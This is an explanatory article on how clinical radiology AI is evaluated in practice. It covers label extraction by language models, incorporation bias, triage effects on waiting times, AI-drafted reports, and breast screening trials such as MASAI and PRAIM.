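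The vendor had not trained the fracture program specifically for bone fragility, and the children's bones were unlike most of those it had been trained on. Repeated breaks and healing had changed their shape, and many of the children had metal rods in their legs. In the 86 disputed places, the program missed 52 fractures and made 24 false marks. Its accuracy per examination was 75 percent, compared with about 90 percent in earlier research on adults.

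Case mix could reverse the result for mammograms. The four consultants in Singapore each read 250 mammograms with cancer and 250 without, which makes 1,000 readings of each kind:

| | AI right, consultant wrong | Consultant right, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 readings with cancer | 157 | 66 |
| 1,000 readings without cancer | 17 | 79 |

In ordinary screening, only about 4 women in 1,000 have cancer, so nearly all disagreements would concern healthy women. If the AI and the consultants behaved as they did in the study, the consultants would be right in about 82 percent of disagreements, compared with 45 percent in the study, mostly because they would dismiss the AI's false alarms. When they disagreed about a woman who did have cancer, the AI would still be right more than twice as often as the consultant.

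Overall rates like these are therefore a poor guide to how a radiologist should treat the next disagreement. A screening radiologist who noticed that the AI was wrong four times out of five might start to dismiss its flags quickly, including the few that mattered most. The 157 cancers in the table are already examples of such flags being dismissed, because in each of those readings the AI had flagged the mammogram and a consultant who apparently could see its output still reported no cancer.

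### How language models extract diagnoses from reports

Experts can review 95 disputed scans, but not every scan a hospital produces in a year. So researchers who monitor AI on a large scale use the radiologists' reports as the reference standard, and increasingly have a language model read them. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues did this for 52,719 head CT reports in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model*, to evaluate a program that detects bleeding inside the skull.

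Three residents first labelled 500 reports by hand, recording whether there was a bleed and its type, location, age and size. Board-certified radiologists checked 100 of these. The researchers wrote instructions for the language model GPT-4o, refined them on the other 400 reports and tested the result on the 100 the radiologists had checked. They then applied the model to the remaining reports and compared its labels with the program's outputs.

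The task takes more than searching for the word "haemorrhage", because "no evidence of haemorrhage" describes a normal scan and "unchanged haemorrhage" describes a bleed that doctors already know about. On the test reports, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.92 for agreement with the specialists, a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 97 percent.

The bleeding detector had a sensitivity of 81.5 percent and a specificity of 97.4 percent when measured against the extracted labels, compared with 93.6 percent and 92.3 percent in the data behind its FDA clearance. Against the extracted labels, it found 95.9 percent of large bleeds but only 75.2 percent of small ones, and 86.8 percent of acute bleeds compared with 66.8 percent of chronic ones. A hospital could use these figures to tell radiologists which bleeds to look for most carefully when the AI has flagged nothing.

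Small labelling errors can distort these figures because bleeds are uncommon. The final data had 3,136 scans labelled as showing a bleed and about 45,000 labelled as bleed-free. If GPT-4o had wrongly labelled 1 percent of the bleed-free scans as bleeds, about 450 of the 3,136 bleed labels would be false, and the detector would seem to have missed nearly all of those bleeds. A test on 100 reports is too small to distinguish a 1 percent error rate from a 3 percent one.

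Chavoshi and colleagues also excluded about 4,500 scans that either showed bleeding after surgery or had left the radiologist uncertain. Excluding uncertain cases makes the labels more reliable, but it removes many of the scans on which a radiologist would most want to know whether to trust the AI.

Even when a language model extracts a report's findings correctly, its labels repeat any errors in the report, including missed bleeds. Another evaluation applied a similar method to 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices. When radiologists reviewed 200 randomly selected cases, the language model's labels almost always matched the reports, but the original radiologists, working with AI, had found only 93.6 percent of the bleeds.

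### Why reports written with AI in view are biased

The misses matter more when they are related to the AI being evaluated. Radiologists who see the AI output while writing their reports repeat some of its errors, so comparing the AI with those reports partly compares it with itself. This problem is called incorporation bias.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 head scans show a bleed, and the AI correctly flags 80 of these but also flags 27 normal scans. Radiologists who cannot see the flags report 95 of the bleeds and make no false reports. When they can see the flags, they accept all 80 correct ones, but they also accept 10 of the false ones and search unflagged scans less carefully.

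| | AI hidden | AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags that radiologists report as bleeds | 77 | 80 |
| False flags that radiologists report as bleeds | 0 | 10 |
| Bleeds the AI missed but radiologists report | 18 | 12 |
| Apparent sensitivity of the AI | 77 of 95 (81%) | 90 of 102 (88%) |
| Share of its flags that seem correct | 77 of 107 (72%) | 90 of 107 (84%) |

The AI performs the same in both columns, with a true sensitivity of 80 percent. When the radiologists can see its results, they do worse: they report three fewer real bleeds and report ten false ones. Yet the AI appears to have improved. A hospital that relied on these figures would rate its AI highest when its radiologists had stopped correcting it.

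The same doubt applies to the fall in rejected embolism flags, because those radiologists could also see the AI's output when they wrote their reports. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their nodule study, where it would have made the AI look better than it was. But they found so little agreement between the radiologists and the AI that the AI probably had little influence on the reports.

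Hospitals can avoid the bias by testing the AI against reports that radiologists wrote before it was installed, as in Utrecht, but those reports don't show how radiologists behave once they have it. Having radiologists read each exam first without the AI and then with it, and storing both versions, would provide an independent reading as well as the final decision.

A cheaper option is for experts to reread a random sample of scans without seeing the report or the AI output. The sample has to include scans on which the radiologist and the AI agreed. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues assumed that both were right on all 3,221 such scans in Utrecht. This assumption doesn't affect the count of how often each was right when they disagreed, but any scan with a clot that both missed would have been recorded as healthy.

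## Effects on reading time, queues and reports

AI can also change how fast radiologists work and how long patients wait for a result. Researchers use the word efficiency for at least four quantities, and an AI can improve one of them without improving the others:

- Reading time runs from opening a scan to finishing its report.
- Waiting time runs from the end of the scan until a radiologist opens it.
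- Turnaround time runs from the end of the scan to the signed report, so it includes waiting, reading and any delay before the signature.
- Throughput is the number of scans a radiologist reads per shift.

Suppose a scan waits 50 minutes and takes another 10 to read and sign. Moving it to the front of the queue could cut its turnaround from 60 minutes to 10 without making the radiologist any faster. Software that cut reading time from 10 minutes to 8 would save this patient only 2 minutes, but over 40 such scans it would save the radiologist 80 minutes, enough to read ten more.

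Wenderott, Krups and colleagues (2024) reviewed 48 studies of AI in routine work in *Effects of artificial intelligence implementation on efficiency in medical imaging*. In one, by Batra and colleagues, average turnaround for lung-clot scans fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes with AI triage, while reading time for scans that showed a clot stayed at about 26 minutes. The saving probably came from scans spending less time in the queue. Few studies allow this comparison. Mansuri, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Report Interpretation Times for Radiology Residents* that researchers usually measure turnaround and have little data on reading time itself.

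### How triage changes the queue

Many hospitals read scans in order of arrival, according to *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, and the referring doctor's urgency label is often vague or incomplete. Triage software adds its own estimate of urgency.

Suppose six head CTs, A to F, are waiting in that order, and one radiologist needs 10 minutes for each. The software flags C and F and moves them to the front, so the new order is C, F, A, B, D, E.

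| Scan, in order of arrival | What it shows | AI flag | Wait without AI | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No bleed | No | 0 min | 20 min |
| B | Small bleed | No | 10 min | 30 min |
| C | No bleed | Yes | 20 min | 0 min |
| D | No bleed | No | 30 min | 40 min |
| E | No bleed | No | 40 min | 50 min |
| F | Large bleed | Yes | 50 min | 10 min |

Patient F, who has the large bleed, waits 10 minutes instead of 50. The false alert on scan C makes patients A, B and F each wait 10 minutes longer than if the software had flagged only F. Patient B, whose bleed the software missed, waits 20 minutes longer than without AI. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* lists this as an unsolved problem of triage.

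The average wait is 25 minutes with or without the AI. Reordering the queue only moves delay from some patients to others, which is worthwhile if the patients who move forward would be harmed more by waiting. To shorten the average wait, the hospital needs faster reading or more radiologists.

The alert also has to arrive before someone opens the scan. The most that triage can save is

waiting time without AI − time until the alert arrives

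If scan F would have waited 50 minutes and its alert took 5 minutes to arrive, triage could save up to 45 minutes, but it would save no time if a radiologist would have opened the scan after 3 minutes, before the alert. At the eight hospital sites with embolism software, radiologists had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived. Processing times in Wenderott's review range from seconds to more than 12 minutes.

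A prompt alert may not change the order in which radiologists read scans if they have to act on it themselves. In *Active Reprioritization of the Reading Worklist Using Artificial Intelligence*, O’Neill, Xi and colleagues (2020) introduced a brain-haemorrhage program in stages at a busy academic department. Pop-up notifications had no effect on waiting time, as Health Imaging reports, but automatic reordering cut it from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes. Momin and colleagues reviewed 38 triage studies and found that software that reordered the list cut turnaround by 43.7 percent, while software that only notified radiologists cut it by 7.6 percent, according to a summary in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

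### A test of brain-haemorrhage triage in Alabama

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage et al., 2024) tested Aidoc's triage software at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Emergency radiologists and neuroradiologists read 3,716 head CTs without AI in May and June 2021, and 6,238 with it between late September and early December. When the software detected a bleed, it notified the radiologists in a floating pop-up window.

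A panel of radiologists set the reference standard by reviewing every scan where the report and the AI disagreed, plus a subset of the rest.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Mean turnaround for scans with a bleed | 147.1 min | 149.9 min |

Only the fall in specificity was statistically significant. The fall was small, but it implies about 34 false reports of bleeding in the second period, when the earlier rate would have produced about 10. The gain in sensitivity would mean about four fewer missed bleeds, but that could easily be due to chance. We would expect extra false reports if radiologists accepted some false flags. But Savage and colleagues compared two periods instead of randomly assigning scans, so something else could have changed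 between them. The panel also reviewed only some of the scans on which the report and the AI agreed, so it could have missed errors common to both.

The researchers suggested that such accurate specialists had little room to improve, and that a pop-up outside the reading list may have slowed them down. Aidoc told Radiology Business, in *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, that it had since updated the algorithm, and that the tool's main value was speed and catching rare misses. It also objected to using turnaround time as the outcome, because radiologists often tell the treating doctor about a bleed immediately and finish the report later. This is a fair criticism of turnaround as a measure of patient benefit, since an AI could prompt radiologists to call sooner without finishing the report sooner, although the study offers no evidence that this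 happened.

### Why some hospitals report faster results

Triage can save more time where scans normally wait for hours. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (Ginat, 2021) measured how long 8,723 head CTs waited before radiologists opened them at an academic medical centre that used Aidoc's software.

| Patients | Scans flagged | Median delay if not flagged | Median delay if flagged |
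|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 201 of 3,599 | 16 min | 14 min |
| Inpatients | 1,457 of 3,587 | 298 min | 298 min |
| Outpatients | 39 of 418 | 326 min | 35 min |
| Other | 132 of 1,119 | 14 min | 18 min |

Emergency scans already had short waits, so flagging them could save little time. Outpatient scans waited hours, and few were flagged, so those that were stood out. Inpatient scans waited nearly as long, but the software flagged 41 percent of them, too many to move them all to the front of the queue. The mean inpatient delay still fell slightly, from 390 to 352 minutes. The table compares flagged with unflagged scans, not the hospital before and after AI, so some of the outpatient gap may come from unflagged scans waiting longer than they used to.

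The largest gain also came from routine scans. In a study by Arbabshirani and colleagues, moving flagged non-urgent head CTs up the reading list cut the median time to a report from 512 to 19 minutes. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* reports that the radiologists did not know the software had reordered the list, so its flags could not have influenced their reading.

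The baseline delay of 147 minutes left plenty of room for improvement, so a short baseline cannot explain the Alabama result. One likely reason is that the pop-up window left the reading list in its original order. Much of the delay may also have come after a radiologist had opened the scan, when triage cannot help. Separate figures for waiting and reading would show whether it did.

Results differ even for the same company's product. Wenderott and colleagues pooled three studies of turnaround for scans that Aidoc's software had flagged for a brain bleed and found no average effect. The studies' results ranged from 11 minutes faster to 13 minutes slower. The 13-minute slowdown came from a Melbourne trauma centre, where *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022) measured the time from the end of the scan to the final report.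 Wenderott and colleagues classify the AI there as a sequential second reader, which adds a step.

The effect on waiting times also depends on staffing, because a radiologist has to be free to read the flagged scan. A department with spare radiologists has no queue to reorder, while unflagged scans may wait much longer in a department that is badly short of them.

Claims that AI triage shortens hospital stays need particular caution. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study in which the average stay for patients with a brain bleed fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after a hospital introduced AI triage. Other changes between the two periods probably contributed, because a report that arrives a few minutes earlier is unlikely to shorten a stay by more than a day.

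### Reading time in laboratories and in routine work

In laboratory studies, AI often makes reading faster. The nine readers in the aneurysm experiment took about a quarter less time with it. In *Deep learning-based detection and classification of airway nodules on CT*, radiologists took an average of 61.8 seconds to find nodules with AI and 83.8 without. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3, although two of the six readers got no faster. But the 227 radiologists in Agarwal's experiment took about 4 percent longer when they could see the AI's probabilities.

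The evidence from routine work is less encouraging. Of the 33 studies in Wenderott's review that measured time, 22 reported a reduction, which was statistically significant in 13. In the review's pooled analysis of four comparable studies of CT reading, the average reduction was 0.60 standard deviations. The 95 percent confidence interval ranged from a reduction of 2.02 to an increase of 0.82, so AI could have made reading much faster or somewhat slower.

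Counting positive studies gives a more favourable picture than pooling the results of all studies, because a count ignores the size of each effect and hospitals may not publish disappointing results. More than half of the 48 studies had actual or potential conflicts of interest, and only one of the 45 non-randomised studies had a low risk of bias. A later review, *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging*, counted improvements in 22 of 31 studies that measured efficiency, but this count has the same weakness.

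How radiologists use the AI explains part of the variation. For chest CT, Yacoub and colleagues found that average reading time fell from 7 minutes 1 second to 5 minutes 28 seconds when the AI output was visible from the start. Vassallo and colleagues found that average reading time rose by 33 seconds when radiologists consulted the AI after their normal reading. However, Diao and colleagues measured a 17 percent reduction when radiologists also consulted the AI after their normal reading.

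Faster reading may not mean many more scans per shift. If a radiologist reads ten chest CTs in a shift, the 93 seconds saved per scan in Yacoub's study add up to about 16 minutes, and false alerts on other scans could use up some of that time. Only three of the 48 studies estimated how much work the AI saved, and none measured its effect on mental workload.

### What teleradiologists think of a bleeding detector

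*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists in a national teleradiology practice. They all had access to CINA, a commercial program that shows suspected bleeding on head CTs during the read.

| Opinion | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with me | 50.8% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |
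| The AI has shortened my reading time | 10.8% |
| The AI makes me less likely to overlook a subtle bleed on a busy shift | 35.4% |
| Time spent on false alerts outweighs the benefits | 33.8% |
| Frequent false alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
| I look less thoroughly when the AI finds nothing | 6.2% |

A radiologist who trusts the AI only when it agrees with them can gain confidence from it but can't use it to correct a mistake. Some respondents may take a second look when the AI disagrees even if they don't trust it, which would explain why more than a third think it protects them from overlooking a bleed. Seven respondents complained in writing that the output was sometimes missing or arrived after they had started or finished dictating.

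Four of the 65 said they looked less thoroughly after a negative output, and none of the four was a neuroradiologist. The true number is probably higher, because people may not notice that they are searching less or may not want to admit it. The experienced breast screeners in Taib's experiment missed far more cancers when the AI had left them unmarked. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in German screening, the median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds for unclassified ones, though normal examinations are also easier to read.

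### Reports that AI drafts

A draft report saves time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than writing one. On average, that means

time to check a draft + share of drafts that need editing × time to edit < time to write a report

Suppose radiologists accept 64 percent of drafts unchanged and need 40 seconds to write a report themselves. If checking each draft takes 15 seconds and editing the other 36 percent takes another 40 seconds each, the average is about 29 seconds per report, which saves 11 seconds. If checking takes 30 seconds and editing takes another 50, the average is 48 seconds, which is 8 seconds slower than working without drafts.

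The 64 percent comes from a study of more than 1,500 drafts that Eun Kyoung Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, cites in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*. She also describes a prospective trial in which 22 radiologists read nearly 12,000 chest X-rays. AI assistance cut their reading time by 15 percent, from about 189 to 160 seconds.

A Singapore hospital reported a much larger time saving. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026), Sridharan, Png and colleagues had eight radiologists report 1,054 chest X-rays from the live reading list without AI. After a four-week gap, the same radiologists reported the same X-rays with the AI ordering the list and suggesting findings for the report. Median reading time fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and for X-rays the AI classed as normal it fell to 12 seconds.

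Average turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82, but AI is unlikely to have caused the whole reduction. Sridharan and colleagues measured turnaround from the start of the reading session, not from the end of the scan. If the radiologists had shared the X-rays equally, each would have had about 130, which would take four to nine hours to read at 2 to 4 minutes per X-ray. An average delay of more than 14 hours therefore probably includes long periods when nobody was reading. The second session used saved X-rays, so it may have had fewer interruptions.

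The effect of reordering is easier to see within the AI session, where the median turnaround was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 minutes for normal ones. Without the AI, urgency made no significant difference to turnaround.

#### How good the drafts are

The quality of AI-written reports varies widely between models. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three thoracic radiologists judged reports on 478 emergency patients without knowing who or what had written them. Each patient had six reports, one from each of five models and one that a radiologist had written during normal work.

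| Author of the report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Acceptable with at most minor changes | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

Unsupported statements are details that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image the model never received. AIRead did better than the radiologists on misses and acceptability, but at least one author is affiliated with its maker, Soombit.ai. Residents wrote most of the human reports from the first two years, and the median human report was five words long. The judges considered 43.5 percent of the radiologists' reports acceptable without changes. Since colleagues would edit each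 other's reports too, an edit doesn't always mean that a draft was wrong.

### Why editing a draft differs from judging a flag

Unlike a flag, a draft puts statements in the report that stay there unless the radiologist changes them. Radiologists have to notice that the image doesn't support a false statement before they can remove it, and they have to search without a prompt to find anything the draft missed. The experiments with missing marks suggest that this unprompted search is harder for experienced readers.

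The Singapore radiologists removed at least one suggested finding from 46.7 percent of reports and added a finding to only 3.1 percent. Sridharan and colleagues interpret both figures as signs of vigilance. The removals show that the radiologists were not accepting everything, but the study did not check whether they were right to remove those findings. Additions could be rare because the AI seldom missed anything, or because the radiologists seldom looked beyond its suggestions. The researchers could test this by comparing the two reports on each X-ray. A finding that a radiologist reported without AI but left out with it might be a miss that the AI caused.

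Radiologists also need more than the current image to check some statements in a draft report. If the draft describes a nodule as unchanged, the radiologist has to open the earlier scan to confirm it. If there is no earlier scan, the radiologist has to notice that the comparison is invented. Hong estimates that 15 to 20 percent of generated reports contain unsupported statements.

The Singapore software required radiologists to accept or reject each suggested finding before they could sign, so part of the draft worked like a series of separate flags. These responses also give the hospital a clearer record of disagreement than edited text, where a correction and a change of wording can look alike. But radiologists still have to add anything the software missed. Researchers could directly test whether radiologists catch errors in drafts by inserting false statements, removing true findings,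 and counting how many of these errors remain in the signed reports. Neither Sridharan's study nor Lim's did this.

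## Breast screening that uses AI to decide how many radiologists read

Removing a reading saves more of a radiologist's time than speeding one up. In European breast screening, two people usually read every mammogram, although more than 99 percent of the women screened have no cancer. Screening programs could use AI to rank mammograms by risk and give a second reading only to the few that look most suspicious.

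### Double reading and the consensus meeting

In double reading, two readers examine the same mammogram to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. European guidelines recommend it because one reader misses cancers that another would see. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one additional cancer found for about every 2,300 extra readings.

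Programmes settle disagreements between the two readers at a consensus meeting, which the UK calls arbitration. In Germany, two radiologists read independently, and if either finds a mammogram suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist. In the Swedish region of Skåne, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, and either can refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists. Some UK centres arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others review every proposed recall. These meetings spare many healthy women a recall, and the people at them decide what happens when the AI and a radiologist disagree.

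### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Skåne, compared standard double reading with using an AI score to decide the number of readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods after their mammograms had been taken. In the AI group, a commercial AI program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

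Lång and colleagues published results by score for the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Women | Radiologists reading | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

(The AI failed to score the other 306 mammograms, which had standard double reading.)

With these numbers, the procedure needs about 1.08 readings per woman instead of 2, or 46 percent fewer. Consensus meetings add readings in both groups, which lowers the reduction to 44 percent.

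The AI also influenced how radiologists read. They saw the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the mammogram first without and then with the AI's marks on suspicious areas. For the highest-risk 1 percent of mammograms, they had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection, recalls and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the follow-up results.

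| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists detected 76 more cancers in the AI group, a statistically significant increase of 29 percent, with only 83 more recalls. The false-positive rate was nearly the same in both groups.

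### Why interval cancers matter more than detection

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen. These cancers tend to be more aggressive and have higher mortality than those found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*.

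A higher detection rate may just mean that screening finds more slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. If screening finds dangerous cancers in time, fewer cancers should appear between screens. The rate of these interval cancers also helps show whether single reading is safe, because a cancer that the only radiologist missed may cause symptoms before the next screen.

In MASAI, the interval cancer rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers because AI would save readings. The upper end of the interval was below that limit, but the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer that were larger than 2 centimetres or more advanced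 (38 compared with 48). Gommers and colleagues present these differences as descriptive only.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but only part of it reflects a drop in interval cancers, which count as the missed cases. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without). If AI had found just those 11 extra cancers, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8 to about 77 percent. The rest of the increase comes from about 65 cancers with no counterpart in the control group during follow-up. Similar cancers in the control group may surface at a later screen or never, and some of the difference may be chance.

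One reason for the modest effect on interval cancers may be that the AI gives many of them unremarkable scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave 87.1 percent of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, but only 45.0 percent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read each of the other 55 percent. A newer version raised the share for screen-detected cancers to 93.5 percent but left the share for interval cancers almost unchanged, at 44.5 percent.

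### The PRAIM study in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the PRAIM study, which kept two readers and used AI to support them. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. For each mammogram, radiologists chose whether to use the AI maker's viewing software or their usual viewer. The study put a woman in the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the AI viewer. In 59 percent of that group, only one reader had used it.

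This choice biased the comparison. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal, and radiologists could see the tag in the reading list before choosing a viewer. Some read the normal-tagged mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the control group had a larger share of suspicious cases.

To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to mammograms for which either viewer was about equally likely to be chosen, based on the AI's tag and the two readers.

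| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6 percent higher with AI (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8 percent), and the recall rate was 2.5 percent lower, which was not statistically significant. Before adjustment, the recall rate was clearly higher with AI.

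The researchers also applied their method to a placebo intervention, which should have no effect. The estimated difference was 0.8 percent, with a confidence interval from −9.9 to +11.6 percent. They take this as a sign that no bias remained, but the interval is too wide to rule out a bias of several percent.

### How the safety net handles disagreement

PRAIM's AI also had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent of mammograms it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read the mammogram without seeing this rating. If they called it normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to confirm or change their decision.

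In the AI group, 3,959 mammograms met the threshold, and the alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their decision after 1,077 of these alerts (48 percent). These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one cancer for every 11 alerts. A typical reading with an alert took 99 seconds, more than three times as long as a reading of an unclassified mammogram.

The other radiologist might have flagged some of these 204 cancers, so the researchers' statement that screening would have missed them without the safety net is probably too strong. The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the study's overall gain of 1.0 per 1,000, so the safety net could still account for most of the benefit.

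Radiologists also sent 8,032 mammograms to consensus although the AI had tagged them as normal. The two kinds of disagreement had very different yields:

| | AI highly suspicious, radiologist initially said normal | AI said normal, radiologist suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 2,233 | 8,032 |
| Recalls | 541 | 1,905 |
| Cancers | 204 | 20 |

With the safety net, radiologists record their assessment before seeing an AI result that suggests cancer, but they see a result that suggests no cancer before they assess the images. They rejected 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up can show how many of the women concerned had cancer. The researchers plan to examine this after two to three years.

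### How radiologists read when they know the score

Lång and colleagues expected the risk score to change radiologists' judgment, and they designed MASAI to use this effect. Radiologists who know that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should recall fewer healthy women. When they see a high score, they should search harder and be more willing to recall.

The unchanged false-positive rate suggests that the score did not cause radiologists to recall more healthy women overall. But that rate does not count cancers that radiologists missed because the AI had scored them low. The interval cancer results are more reassuring about missed cancers, although they do not isolate the effect of the score.

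Radiologists often overrode the AI. In the interim analysis, they recalled only 189 of the 490 women in the highest-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Of those 189 women, 136 had cancer. Follow-up of the other 301 women would show how often the radiologists were right to override the AI.

PRAIM's raw counts offer limited evidence of how a "normal" tag affects readers, because the AI also analysed the control group's mammograms without showing radiologists the results in their usual viewer. Radiologists sent almost the same share of normal-tagged mammograms to consensus in both groups, 5.2 percent with AI and 5.1 percent without. But they found 13 cancers per 100,000 normal-tagged mammograms in the AI group (20 cancers), compared with 23 per 100,000 in the control group (25 cancers). These counts are small, and the rates are not adjusted for differences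 between readers. Radiologists may search less carefully after seeing the tag, but chance or selection could also explain the gap.

### When only the AI is suspicious

ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, shows what happens when AI flags enter a consensus meeting. Two radiologists read mammograms from nearly 55,000 women without seeing the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. A mammogram that either radiologist or the AI flagged then went to consensus. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports the recall rates and the share of recalled women who had cancer:

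| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after consensus | Recalled women with cancer | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |

(The last column multiplies the two before it.)

The meetings recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist, yet they found twice as many cancers per AI-only flag. This looks like automation neglect. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as saying that this behaviour may lead studies to underestimate the benefit of AI.

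But part of the difference in cancer rates comes from selection. If radiologists recall only the women with the most convincing AI flags, those women will have a high cancer rate even if few of the other flagged women have cancer. To show whether the radiologists were too strict, the data would have to include later diagnoses among the women they did not recall.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, had such data for 45,602 women screened at two London centres. They replaced the historical second reader with a Google AI and had 22 readers arbitrate the cases that needed arbitration. They then checked which women had cancer at that screen, at the next one about three years later, or in between.

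| When the cancer was diagnosed | Women | Flagged by one reader or the AI | Still recalled after arbitration | Recalled after arbitration with two human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screen | 352 | 99.1% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Between screens | 136 | 32.4% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| At the next screen | 235 | 34.0% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

Before arbitration, the AI and one reader together flagged about a third of the women whose cancer appeared later, roughly twice as many as two human readers did. Arbitration removed most of this advantage. It also spared about 3,900 women without cancer a recall, so a rule to recall everyone the AI flagged would have led to many unnecessary recalls.

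Arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, 80 of them for cancers diagnosed later. Experts had marked the cancer's position in 84 cases. In 24 of these, the AI had marked only the cancer, but in 36 it had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who examined a harmless spot had good reason to dismiss it, even though the woman had cancer. Some of the later cancers may also have been too small for further tests to confirm at the time.

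AI nearly halved the number of ordinary readings but increased arbitration. The number of arbitrated cases rose by 142 percent at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22 percent at the centre that reviewed every proposed recall. MASAI had no such increase in consensus meetings, probably in part because its AI could not send a case to consensus by itself.

### What the different designs can measure

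MASAI gives the best evidence on whether a screening programme should adopt its procedure, because random assignment made the two groups of women comparable. But it can't show how the AI changed an individual radiologist's judgment, because the AI group differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible score, the marks and the instruction about the highest-risk cases. Any of these could have produced the extra detections. Randomly hiding the score on some mammograms would isolate the score's effect.

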